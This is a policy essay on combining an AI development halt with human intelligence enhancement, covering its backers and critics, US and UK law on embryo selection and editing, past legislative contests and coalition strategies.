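Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is probably the wealthy backer who comes closest to supporting both enhancement and an AI pause. Mother Jones lists him among the backers of genetic optimisation. In 2021 he gave FLI cryptocurrency that it valued at more than $600 million, and in a January 2025 essay he discussed preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. That would be a real pause, but much too short for genetically enhanced children to grow up before it ended.

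| Person | Reported stake in enhancement | Public position on slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Armstrong | Invested in Orchid and Preventive | Opposed AI regulation in 2023 |
| Peter Thiel | Founders Fund invested in Nucleus | Fears stagnation and world government more |
| Marc Andreessen | Listed by Mother Jones as a backer; company not named | Opposes any slowdown |
| Sam Altman | Early investor in polygenic screening; household invested in Preventive | Has supported a slower pace since September 2026 |
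| Elon Musk | Owns a brain-implant company; reportedly used Orchid | Signed the 2023 letter; supported a slower pace in September 2026 |
| Vitalik Buterin | Listed by Mother Jones as a backer; company not named | Would prepare for an emergency pause of a year or two |

### People who want a halt and smarter humans

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for enhancement on their book's website, but their political demand is a halt to AI development, and people can join their campaign without supporting enhancement. They offer to postpone the argument with anyone who objects to enhancement, on religious or other grounds, but don't promise to drop the idea afterwards.

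Benson-Tilsen separates the two causes further. He spent about a decade on AI alignment, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that the problem was too hard for him and for everyone else now working on it. He thinks the next dollar would do more good if spent on a global ban on AI research, or on human intelligence amplification, than on alignment research, and he guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. But he is no longer sure that enhanced people would solve alignment. They might instead "figure out some other way to make the world safe", which could include persuading others not to build superintelligence.

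He wants to show the public that "reprogenetics", technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children, would be good for families even if AI posed no danger. He tells people that fear of AI is his own reason for doing the work, but he doesn't want anyone to use that fear to justify pressure on parents. He calls this separation a "motivational firewall". It is a serious answer to the Catholic objection to using people as instruments, because parents would be choosing for their own child's sake rather than to supply the state with alignment researchers.

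Keeping the motive for enhancement separate from the proposal itself is a fragile political strategy. When Mother Jones profiled Benson-Tilsen, it described his idea as making "superbabies" to stop something like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He had been open about his motive, but most readers will not separate it from the proposal as carefully as he does. If he had hidden it, its discovery would have done more damage.

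He is also less worried about running out of time than many people who want a halt. Mother Jones reports that he puts the chance of AI turning disastrously against human interests at around 20 per cent by 2050. Spread evenly from 2026, that is about 0.9 per cent a year. If the risk stayed at that level, the world would have a 69 per cent chance of avoiding this for 40 years. At the 5 per cent a year he has used as an illustration, the chance would be 13 per cent. On his own estimate, then, enhancement would probably arrive in time even without a halt, though he still gives the halt priority.

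Chase Denecke, who writes as GeneSmith, ran the embryo-editing company Bootstrap Bio until it closed in late 2025. He and Ben Korpan founded it after writing a popular 2023 essay about editing adults' genes to make them smarter. They wrote that everyone's life might depend on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" could learn to control AI. Denecke has conceded in online discussions that gene editing will probably not help without some kind of pause.

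Their company soon changed direction. Alexander and Swetlitz (2025), in *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push*, quote a post by Gene_Smith explaining that "superbabies might ironically be a faster route" than enhancing adults. This was a technical judgement, but it exposed the company to political objections that adult editing avoids, about embryos and about choosing for a child. Denecke was also open about wanting to do more than prevent disease. He said on a podcast that it was not enough to promise people they would not be sick, and that he wanted to make lives "actually better" (NPR, 2025). The Collinses invested, but the company could not raise enough money to continue. Preventive, which promises only to prevent disease, raised nearly $30 million. Two companies are too few to prove that investors prefer a medical aim, though the polls would give them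 good reason to.

### What critics told Benson-Tilsen

Benson-Tilsen published his appeal on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. Several readers objected strongly, even though many effective altruists worry about AI and are used to strange ideas.

One reader said that reopening any discussion of eugenics harmed the movement's work in poor countries and drove away people from racial groups that eugenicists had persecuted, and was tired of writing that comment "every 6 months". Benson-Tilsen replied that his proposal was opposed to eugenics because it would leave choices to individual couples. He rejects paying certain kinds of people to have children, avoids the word "enhancement" because it presumes a standard of what is better, and wants disability groups to have an equal say in the rules. But he does not think developers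 must win everyone over before they proceed.

Another reader answered that Benson-Tilsen isn't in charge of society. If Bulgaria adopted genetic amplification and Romania banned it, the reader argued, history suggests that Bulgarians would come to see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen expects enhanced children to vary so much, and to overlap so much with other children, that nobody could draw a clear line between the groups. That is a fair reply within one country where the technology is cheap, but it is less convincing between two countries, because people don't need a genetic test to know where someone comes from. When Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaires from taking over the technology, he admitted after a long pause that he hadn't thought about it much.

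Religious objections play a smaller part in the exchange. One reader warned that people regard human reproduction as sacred and would need a reason that seemed equally weighty to accept interfering with it. The reader thought preventing disease would qualify, and perhaps raising intelligence, but choosing a child's personality would look like playing God. The reader advised starting with the less controversial uses. Benson-Tilsen preferred to discuss every use now, to be honest with the public, and guessed that opinion on editing for intelligence was split about 30 to 70. Support was only 12 to 19 per cent in the 2018 polls, so the reader was right to urge caution but probably too hopeful about intelligence.

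Other critics thought the plan would not work. One wrote that removing lead from children's surroundings can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point, and questioned why anyone would spend money on speculative biology instead. Benson-Tilsen agreed that removing lead was valuable, but he wants more people of exceptional ability, and the gains from removing lead end once it is gone. Another critic doubted that the children of rich, driven parents would choose to work on existential risk, or would be reliably benevolent themselves. People also ask how someone with an IQ of 200 could control a vastly more intelligent machine. Supporters answer that enhanced people would design the machine's motives before it became that capable, so they would not have to overpower it.

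Benson-Tilsen hopes that enhancement would also show the world it doesn't need to gamble on AI. A critic replied that companies build AI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and available much sooner than any enhanced child, not because they fear a shortage of clever people. The critic seems right, and Benson-Tilsen admitted that he was quite unsure of the point. Without a halt, the prospect of highly intelligent graduates in 2050 gives a company almost no reason to stop building AI in 2027.

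By the end of the exchange, he accepted that intelligence amplification should not immediately become one of the movement's top priorities, and now asked only that some members investigate whether it deserved much more investment.

### How many people back both?

Of the people named here, Yudkowsky, Soares, Benson-Tilsen and Denecke openly want AI stopped or paused and human intelligence raised. They have two small nonprofits, MIRI and the Berkeley Genomics Project, and Denecke's company has closed. Others in the same online circles agree with them, but nobody has published a count. The polls are consistent with millions of sympathisers. No organisation has tried to recruit these sympathisers for both causes at once, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen have each chosen a political approach that doesn't require it.

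## Where can opponents block enhancement, and what happened in past contests?

American companies already sell embryo selection, so opponents would need new laws to stop it. They are better placed to block germline editing, because no American company can legally test it in a pregnancy unless Congress changes its policy. British and European law is stricter.

| Route | United States | United Kingdom | Countries bound by Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention |
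|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection for intelligence | Legal | Illegal for clinics | Outside Article 13; national laws vary |
| Germline editing | Blocked by a yearly spending clause | A crime if anyone implants the embryo | Forbidden |
| Gene therapy to raise healthy adults' intelligence | Needs the FDA's permission | Needs the medicines regulator's permission | Forbidden |
| Brain implants for healthy adults | Need the FDA's permission | Need the device regulator's permission | Outside Article 13 |

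### What American parents can already buy

No federal law limits which traits American parents may screen embryos for. Federal standards require laboratories to read DNA accurately, but they do not require that a score meant to predict IQ actually does so. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have regulated tests designed and run by a single laboratory as medical devices. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, leaving the agency with less power over these scores than it had sought.

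States could restrict embryo selection by giving embryos legal protection, but Alabama's experience shows that this is politically risky. In February 2024 the state's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under its wrongful-death law, and several clinics stopped offering IVF. Within three weeks the Republican legislature gave clinics legal immunity. Louisiana has banned the deliberate destruction of viable IVF embryos since 1986, but its clinics can keep unused embryos frozen or send them to other states.

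Democrats in Congress tried to protect IVF by law. Their Right to IVF Act defined fertility treatment to include genetic testing of embryos, which might have made state bans on screening harder to defend. In September 2024, senators voted 51 to 44 to advance the bill, but it needed 60 votes.

EPPC proposes restrictions that would leave ordinary IVF alone:

- Congress would amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to ban tests that claim to predict an embryo's appearance, intelligence "or other outcomes", or to limit their sale or advertising.
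- Hospitals, clinics and research centres that receive federal money would have to forbid the use of predictive algorithms for screening unrelated to health.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would collect more data on embryo testing and on how many embryos clinics discard.

A limit on advertising would do less than a ban on sales, and companies could challenge it as a restriction on free speech. The condition on federal money would not apply to private clinics that take none. Better data would not stop anyone from selecting an embryo, but opponents could use the count of discarded embryos in later campaigns. The government would first have to rebuild its capacity to collect the data, because the Trump administration dismissed the CDC's IVF monitoring team in April 2025.

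The ordinary rules for medical products would apply to products that adults used to raise their own intelligence. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, so a company would find it harder to justify brain surgery on healthy people than on paralysed ones. But once the agency has approved a product for a disease, American doctors may generally use it for other purposes. Opponents would then probably need a new law to stop doctors from giving a dementia implant to healthy people.

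### How the spending clause stops germline editing

Before a company tests a new drug or biological product on people, it must apply to the FDA for an exemption from the ban on distributing unapproved products. The agency treats an edited embryo intended for pregnancy as such a product. Normally a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.

That 30-day rule explains the odd wording of the clause, which appears as Section 734 in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2026* (2025). The clause bars the FDA from acknowledging an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". It deems the application "to have not been received" and provides that the exemption may not take effect. The 30 days therefore never begin, and a clinic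 that went ahead would be running an unauthorised trial. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money reviewing these applications, officials could not have objected to them, and trials might have started by default.

The wording covers embryos made from edited eggs or sperm as well as embryos edited directly, so it would block the editing version of Benson-Tilsen's preferred method. His other version, repeated selection among unedited cells, might escape the clause because it changes no genes. In that case, the FDA could review an application, but it would still have to approve the use of eggs or sperm grown from stem cells.

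Laboratory research that doesn't lead to a pregnancy needs no such exemption, so in many states private donors may pay scientists to edit embryos. The federal government can't fund this work because a separate yearly clause, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, has since 1996 barred federal health research money from projects that create embryos for research or destroy them. To fund germline enhancement during an AI pause, the government would have to remove both clauses.

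Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, introduced the FDA clause in 2015. Barack Obama signed it into law that December as part of a large spending bill, according to Cohen and Adashi's *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (2016). Congress has renewed it ever since.

The rider came closest to lapsing in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House. A subcommittee left it out of that year's bill, but the full Appropriations Committee restored it by voice vote two weeks later, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*. Aderholt argued that editing embryos had "too many unknowns". His fellow Republican Kay Granger said it would be irresponsible to pay for the FDA to review such risky research, according to WSHU (2019). Supporters of dropping the rider replied that the agency would only review requests, as it does for any other new therapy, and that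 desperate families were already going to countries with weaker oversight.

Some Democrats gave way without agreeing with Aderholt. Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, "reluctantly supported" restoring the clause, and Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* reports that some of her colleagues wanted Congress to debate the ethics separately from the budget. Debbie Wasserman Schultz voted against restoring the clause. She carries a gene variant that raises cancer risk, and she hoped her children might one day be able to remove it from the family. Her story is a weaker argument for editing than it first appears, because embryo screening could probably do that already.

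Both sides complain about making such a decision in a budget. *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law-journal history of Congress's responses to reproductive science, says the 2015 clause cut short a national conversation. In *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, Darnovsky (2019) defends the clause for bringing the United States closer to the policies of most other developed countries and objects to the attempt to remove it.

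The House passed its 2027 spending bill on 4 June 2026 with the clause in it, again as Section 734. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the clause may be a step towards tighter constraints, but Congress has been passing much the same text for over ten years. Congress did not finish the full-year budget in time. A stopgap law funds agencies at 2026 rates until 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). Such laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, as the one in November 2025 did explicitly, so the clause should still apply. Congress must renew it within days, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. The 2019 vote gives supporters of editing little reason to expect Democrats to let the clause lapse.

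### Britain and the Oviedo Convention

Britain's ban on implanting edited embryos is permanent, so opponents don't have to renew it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, amended in 2008, allows clinics to implant only "permitted" embryos, which excludes any with edited DNA. Anyone who implants an edited embryo in a woman can go to prison for up to ten years. Scientists with a licence may edit embryos for research, but they can't grow them for more than 14 days.

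The Act also restricts embryo selection much more than American law does. Clinics may test embryos for a serious illness or disability, for defects that could prevent a live birth and for a few other purposes, such as finding a tissue match for a sick sibling, but not for intelligence. However, *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British patients were getting their embryos' raw genetic data from their clinics and paying the American company Herasight to rank the embryos by predicted IQ. Clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by these scores, but they may struggle to stop a couple who ask for a particular embryo without saying why.

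Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, allows people to modify the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if they do not aim to change descendants' genes. About 30 countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have not signed it, nor has the United States, which was eligible to.

Article 13's limit on purposes also applies to adults. A gene therapy to make a healthy adult more intelligent would violate it even if the therapy involved no embryo and the change could not be inherited. Brain implants and drugs fall outside the article because they do not modify the genome. The treaty also does not prohibit choosing among unmodified embryos for intelligence, though it does forbid choosing a child's sex except to avoid serious disease. A country can withdraw with about three months' notice, so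 the treaty would not stop a government determined to permit enhancement.

In 2019, over 40 countries had laws banning heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* reports that Peter Marks, then the FDA's head of biological products, said the United States might have to reconsider its ban if other countries allowed the practice.

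### Pressure to loosen the rules, and to tighten them

The embryo editing that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported in June 2026 was lawful in New York because nobody intended a pregnancy. The team edited two places in the genome of one-cell embryos using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. They wanted to show that base editing could avoid the damage Crispr had done to embryos in earlier experiments, not to test a treatment. A laboratory at Cambridge is also using base editing, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

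Alexis Komor, who helped develop base editing, called Egli's study a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements" and thought the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists (Tangermann 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Nucleus Genomics, which sells IQ predictions, supported the research, so her suspicion about enhancement is reasonable. But two edits are far fewer than the hundreds that a large gain in intelligence would probably need. The study matters more for the law, because Aderholt and Granger defended the clause mainly on safety grounds. If base editing proves safe, they will have to rely on other arguments, such as ones about embryos and designed children.

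Cathy Tie's company, Origin Genomics, is trying to weaken the same argument with tests on cells in New York. It hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks and says it may be time to reconsider the ban, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026). The spending clause also blocks mitochondrial replacement, a treatment for inherited disease that Tie hopes to offer.

The Center for Genetics and Society reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie has proposed getting around the federal bar through state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. The idea seems weak because legislators wrote most of these laws for people with life-threatening illnesses, and a state cannot override a federal requirement. Even if a court accepted an embryo with a fatal mutation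 as a patient, it would be much harder to argue that a healthy embryo needed a higher IQ.

In 2025 some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might relax the rules because it favoured both deregulation and IVF. But the Republican House has since passed the clause again.

Many specialists in gene therapy want tighter rules. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members treat patients with methods that don't affect descendants, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work, as the death of a trial volunteer did in 1999. If every country obeyed the moratorium and a clinic used heritable editing as soon as the ban expired in 2035, the first edited children would turn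 20 in about 2056. An AI pause that began in 2027 would have to last nearly 30 years for them to help.

### The alliance against human cloning

In November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, announced that it had cloned human embryos. None had grown beyond six cells. The company wanted them for medical research, hoping to grow replacement tissue, and agreed that governments should ban cloning to make babies.

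Conservative Christians founded Americans to Ban Cloning and gained allies on the left. Christianity Today's *Biotech Backlash* lists several opponents of cloning, including Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the feminist health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*; Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth; and Fukuyama. Norsigian told Congress that her opposition did not weaken her support for abortion rights. The allies could call for the same law even though they had different reasons for opposing cloning.

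The House voted 265 to 162 in July 2001 to ban human cloning for any purpose, and again in February 2003 by 241 to 155. The Senate never voted on the ban itself. In 2002 Sam Brownback, a Republican, led the campaign for a complete ban, while a rival group of senators wanted to ban cloning to produce babies but allow it for research. Neither side could get 60 votes. The actor Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed in a riding accident, asked senators to protect the research. Senators who agreed with him could still tell voters that they opposed cloned babies.

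Even Leon Kass's bioethics council divided this way. In July 2002 its members unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children, but only ten of the 17 who took a position supported a four-year moratorium on cloning for research.

Congress has never banned cloning to produce babies, although almost all its members opposed it. In June 2007 House Democrats brought up a bill to ban only this kind of cloning. It failed by 204 votes to 213 because opponents of research cloning thought it would encourage scientists to create cloned embryos and then require those embryos to be destroyed. The anti-cloning alliance had more success outside Congress. Several states passed their own bans, and in March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

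### California pays for stem cells

In 2001 George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which scientists usually obtain by destroying an embryo. Supporters in California responded with a ballot measure, Proposition 71. It let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, including research on cloned embryos, and forbade using the money to clone babies.

Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign. Reeve recorded an advertisement for it shortly before he died in October 2004, and the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, endorsed it. The campaign spent roughly $30 million, and its opponents spent less than $1 million. The opponents included the Catholic bishops, the Center for Genetics and Society, and some feminists, who worried about the women who would supply eggs. On 2 November, 59 per cent of voters approved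 the measure.

California is a liberal state, and the supporters' money must have helped. Missouri is a better test of the opponents' strength. In 2006 its voters approved an amendment protecting stem cell research by 51 per cent to 49. Enthusiasm in California later faded. After 16 years that had produced far fewer cures than many voters had expected, 51 per cent voted in 2020 to provide another $5.5 billion.

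Opponents did better in Washington, where President Bush was on their side. In July 2006 the Senate voted 63 to 37 to expand federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, passing a bill the House had already approved. Bush vetoed it, and the House vote to override him, 235 to 193, fell well short of the required two-thirds.

### Parliament approves mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Some mutations in this DNA cause severe disease. Embryo screening cannot help some of the women who carry these mutations, because all their eggs are affected. In mitochondrial donation, a doctor moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, before or after fertilisation. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's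 mitochondria on to her children.

The Catholic Church in England objected, partly because one version of the technique destroys embryos. The Church of England did not reject the technique in principle but thought the science was not ready. On 3 February 2015, MPs voted 382 to 128 to allow it, in a free vote in which parties did not instruct their members. Three weeks later the House of Lords, where Anglican bishops hold 26 seats, voted 280 to 48 against delaying the change.

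The government had prepared for years. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit the treatment, and the fertility regulator then organised three scientific reviews and a public consultation. MPs also knew about parents such as Sharon Bernardi, who had lost seven children to mitochondrial disease. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children after the treatment.

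Americans with mitochondrial diseases still cannot get mitochondrial replacement in the United States. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced that he had used the technique for a Jordanian couple and had transferred the embryo in Mexico. In 2017 the FDA told him to stop marketing it. Sanford Bishop's subcommittee dropped the spending clause in 2019. Bishop wanted Congress to discuss allowing mitochondrial replacement, but he said "today is not that time" and voted to restore the clause.

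### What decided the votes

| Contest | What would happen if nobody acted | Visible patients | Aim | Result for opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal cloning ban, 2001–2007 | Cloning would have no specific federal ban | Many who hoped for research; few who wanted cloned babies | Research into treatments, and reproduction | Lost, despite two large House majorities |
| Proposition 71, 2004 | The state would not fund the research | Many | Treatment | Lost, 41% to 59% |
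| Mitochondrial donation, 2015 | The treatment would stay illegal | A few families with severe disease | Prevention of disease | Lost, 128 to 382 and 48 to 280 |
| US spending clause, 2019 | The clause would lapse | One member of the committee | Prevention of disease | Won on a voice vote |

Procedure explains the results better than the status quo does. Opponents lost in California and Britain even though the status quo favoured them, and won in 2019 even though it was formally against them, because the subcommittee had removed the clause. Klein could put a single question to voters by collecting signatures, and British ministers could give Parliament a vote on one treatment. Brownback needed 60 senators to pass a separate law. Aderholt only needed to get the clause into a spending bill that Congress has to pass anyway, and few members will hold up the budget over embryo editing.

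Opponents of enhancement have more power over editing embryos than over selecting them, because editing needs the FDA's permission and a spending clause can stop the FDA from giving it. Companies that score embryos don't need permission. To stop them, EPPC would probably have to win the kind of Senate vote that Brownback never got, or persuade states to act one at a time.

Visible patients contributed to all three of the opponents' defeats. They made it politically risky for legislators to vote against research or treatment, because that meant refusing help to people whose names voters knew. But they were not enough to get the clause removed in 2019, only months after He Jiankui's experiment, when the safety of editing was in doubt.

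None of the three older contests closely resembles a vote on raising intelligence. Cloning involved creating a particular kind of child, but hardly anyone was trying to do it. In contrast, thousands of IVF patients could become customers for embryo scores, and clinics would defend their business. Proposition 71 paid for work on cells, and no child with selected genes was born from it. A rich supporter of enhancement could finance a ballot measure, as Klein did, but would have to persuade voters to pay for something most of them told pollsters they opposed.

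Britain's decision comes closest, because Parliament knowingly allowed doctors to make a genetic change that descendants could inherit. But ministers reassured MPs that the donor's mitochondria would not affect a child's personal characteristics, and they declined to call the treatment genetic modification because it didn't alter nuclear DNA. An MP could therefore vote for it and still oppose every form of enhancement. Nearly all the genes that influence intelligence are in the nucleus, so the government's main reassurance in 2015 would be an argument against editing for intelligence.

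Advocates of the pause-and-enhance plan could reply that superintelligence threatens everyone and so puts everyone in the position of a patient, but no legislature has voted on that argument. A legislator who accepted it could still vote to ban superintelligence and leave the law on embryos unchanged.

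## Could one coalition carry both halves, or would separate ones do better?

Separate coalitions would probably do better. A coalition for AI restraint can stay broad only if it leaves enhancement out, and supporters of embryo selection don't need its help because the practice is already legal in the United States. Germline editing is a harder case because Congress blocks it, so some people who dislike enhancement would have to vote to allow it.

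Campaigners could arrange the politics in four ways:

1. In a joint platform, every member endorses both AI restraint and enhancement.
2. In a trade of votes, each group votes for something it doesn't want in return for votes on something it wants more.
3. In separate campaigns, some organisations work for AI restraint and others for enhancement, and neither side attacks the other.
4. In a sequence, everyone works on AI restraint first and argues about enhancement later.

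### An invented legislature

Suppose that a legislature has 100 members and that a bill needs 60 votes, as most bills in effect do in the US Senate.

| Members | Would vote to restrain AI | View of enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Yes | Ban it |
| 24 | Yes | Allow it |
| 22 | No | Allow it |
| 16 | No | Ban it |

AI restraint passes with 62 votes, but a new ban on enhancement fails with 54. If the law already bans enhancement, a bill to lift the ban also fails, with 46. Neither side can change the law on enhancement, so the existing law stays in place.

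These numbers overstate support for AI restraint, since far fewer than 62 senators have backed a halt. They also leave supporters of enhancement with only a thin margin, because the new ban would pass if six members changed their minds.

### A joint platform

Now suppose that a single bill restrains AI and lifts a ban on enhancement. 24 members like both halves, 16 dislike both, and 60 like only one. The sponsors must win over 36 of those 60, although AI restraint alone would have passed without changing anybody's mind. Even if all 22 who support only enhancement agreed, the bill would still need votes from 14 members who want enhancement banned.

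A joint platform is attractive because its members agree in advance how the halt should end. A coalition that agrees only on the halt may break up as soon as somebody proposes to end it.

Whether sponsors can change people's beliefs depends on how deeply those beliefs are held. The political scientist Paul Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, separated "core" beliefs, such as how much governments should regulate markets, from "secondary" ones. He assumed that coalitions form around shared core beliefs, that these stay much the same for a decade or more, and that experience mostly changes secondary beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, set out the resulting prediction that people will give up secondary beliefs before they admit weaknesses in their core ones.

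A Catholic bishop's conviction that nobody may discard an embryo is surely a core belief. A secular voter's worry that editing is unsafe or expensive is probably a secondary one, which good evidence or a subsidy might remove. A joint platform could therefore work among people who object to editing because of safety or price, but it would fail with most religious conservatives, who give the present alliance much of its reach.

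The prediction is also awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who treat the halt as essential and enhancement as the most promising of several ways out. If a joint platform ran into trouble, they would probably drop enhancement first.

The evidence for Sabatier's theory is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt report that some coalitions stayed stable while others lost members. Dowding, in a chapter also called *The advocacy coalition framework*, finds most of the theory's hypotheses fairly trivial and seldom confirmed. Ingold and colleagues add that people may not yet have settled beliefs about a new issue. This applies more to AI than to embryos, which churches have argued about for decades. Views on AI may still change a good deal, but religious teaching on embryos probably won't.

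### A trade of votes

Supporters of enhancement need 14 more votes to lift a ban, and they might offer votes on AI in exchange. Such a trade works if each side has votes the other needs and both keep their promises. In the invented legislature, AI restraint already passes, so its supporters don't need more votes. The 24 members who want AI restrained and enhancement allowed could threaten to vote against AI restraint unless their allies helped to lift the ban. But the threat would be hard to believe, because people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone won't let it go ahead over a disagreement about embryos.

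Their allies could make the same threat more credibly, since many of them fear harms from AI that are less severe than extinction. Suppose the 38 members who want both technologies restricted refused to restrain AI unless six supporters of enhancement voted for an enhancement ban. The ban would then pass with exactly 60 votes. Some supporters of enhancement would probably agree, because they think a world without enhancement is far better than extinction.

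A treaty would make this bargain more likely. The Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, so if all 100 members voted, AI restraint would be five votes short. Its sponsors could win five members who oppose enhancement by offering them a ban, but six supporters of enhancement would then have to vote against their convictions. It would be much harder to win five members who favour enhancement by offering to lift an existing ban, because 14 opponents of enhancement would have to vote against theirs.

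Many of the plan's opponents also can't trade concessions. Weible and Nohrstedt list the hypothesis that leaders of groups founded on a cause are less free to compromise in public than leaders of groups that protect their members' material interests. A union might accept weaker liability rules in return for stronger job protections, but a bishop who accepted embryo selection in return for an AI treaty would be giving up the teaching he is there to defend.

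Coalition members might also break their promises. If the vote on AI came first, those who got what they wanted from it could then vote as they pleased on enhancement. Sponsors could prevent this by putting both measures in one bill, but they would then need 60 people to vote for both measures together.

### Separate campaigns

Allies can want the same law without sharing principles. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but not on anything deeper. One person may want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. The commission that wrote the American sentencing guidelines reached such an agreement. Its seven members could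 not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness and lacked the evidence to tell which sentences deterred crime, so they based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

AI restraint suits such an agreement because a teacher who fears for her job, an evangelical who thinks machines threaten human dignity and a researcher who expects extinction can all support the same halt. Similar allies won a smaller contest in 2025, after the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. Left-wing Democrats, union leaders, very religious conservatives and populists such as Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene all opposed the provision, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. But those allies only had to reject one clause, while allies who wanted to halt AI would have to agree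 on what to put into law.

The two sides want opposite results on enhancement, so they can only agree to leave the subject alone. Sunstein thinks such silence can be a form of respect, because it avoids needless attacks on people's deepest commitments. But he was writing mainly about judges, and he points out that democratic politics has no taboo on arguing from first principles.

He also described the reverse kind of agreement, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, they know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. The Declaration's objection to "altering" humanity and its conditions for ending the prohibition both fit this description.

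Allies don't even have to like one another. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers did so because the laws shut down their legal competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that regulation lasts when one group makes the moral case and another, which expects to profit, supplies money and political help.

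Churches and safety researchers make the moral case for AI restraint, while actors and teachers support it to protect their jobs. Embryo-screening companies have a commercial reason to join, since parents may pay less to select for intelligence if machines will do all the intellectual work, but some of their investors also have money in AI.

Groups that expect to profit from a law care about its details, and the details they want can undermine what their allies hoped to achieve. In 1977 Congress required expensive scrubbers at all new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulfur coal, because burning cleaner coal no longer saved a power company the cost of a scrubber. Leading AI companies could similarly support a slowdown that kept out new rivals but let the leaders keep building. Many campaigners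 might accept that as a success, but it would not give enhanced children time to grow up.

Opponents of germline editing have a similar mixture of allies in the churches and the gene-therapy companies.

Separate campaigns work for methods that are already legal, as long as opponents can't find six more votes for a ban, but they fail for methods the law forbids, because a truce leaves the prohibition in place. The truce also doesn't bind anybody; EPPC, for example, is already asking for laws against intelligence scores.

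The campaigns can still help each other a little. Weible and Nohrstedt distinguish weak coordination, in which allies exchange information or adjust their behaviour, from strong coordination, in which they plan and act together. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that FLI representatives shared the leaders' letter with journalists. They could do that without agreeing with evangelicals about embryos. A shared budget would be riskier, because donors would ask what else their money was paying for.

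*The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions, recommends "supportive non-coordination". The writer wants conservatives in the movement but has "zero interest in pretending to be conservative".

### AI restraint first, enhancement later

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather win the halt first and argue about enhancement afterwards. This works if the halt is secure enough to survive that argument, if nobody passes a new ban on enhancement in the meantime, and if enough opponents later change their minds. Some might, because a halt would postpone the cures and wealth they had hoped to get from AI, which could make them more open to enhancing scientists' intelligence.

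Waiting to allow enhancement would lengthen the halt, however. If the halt began in 2027 and legislators allowed enhancement only in 2037, enhanced children born three years later would turn 20 in 2060, so the halt would have to last 33 years.

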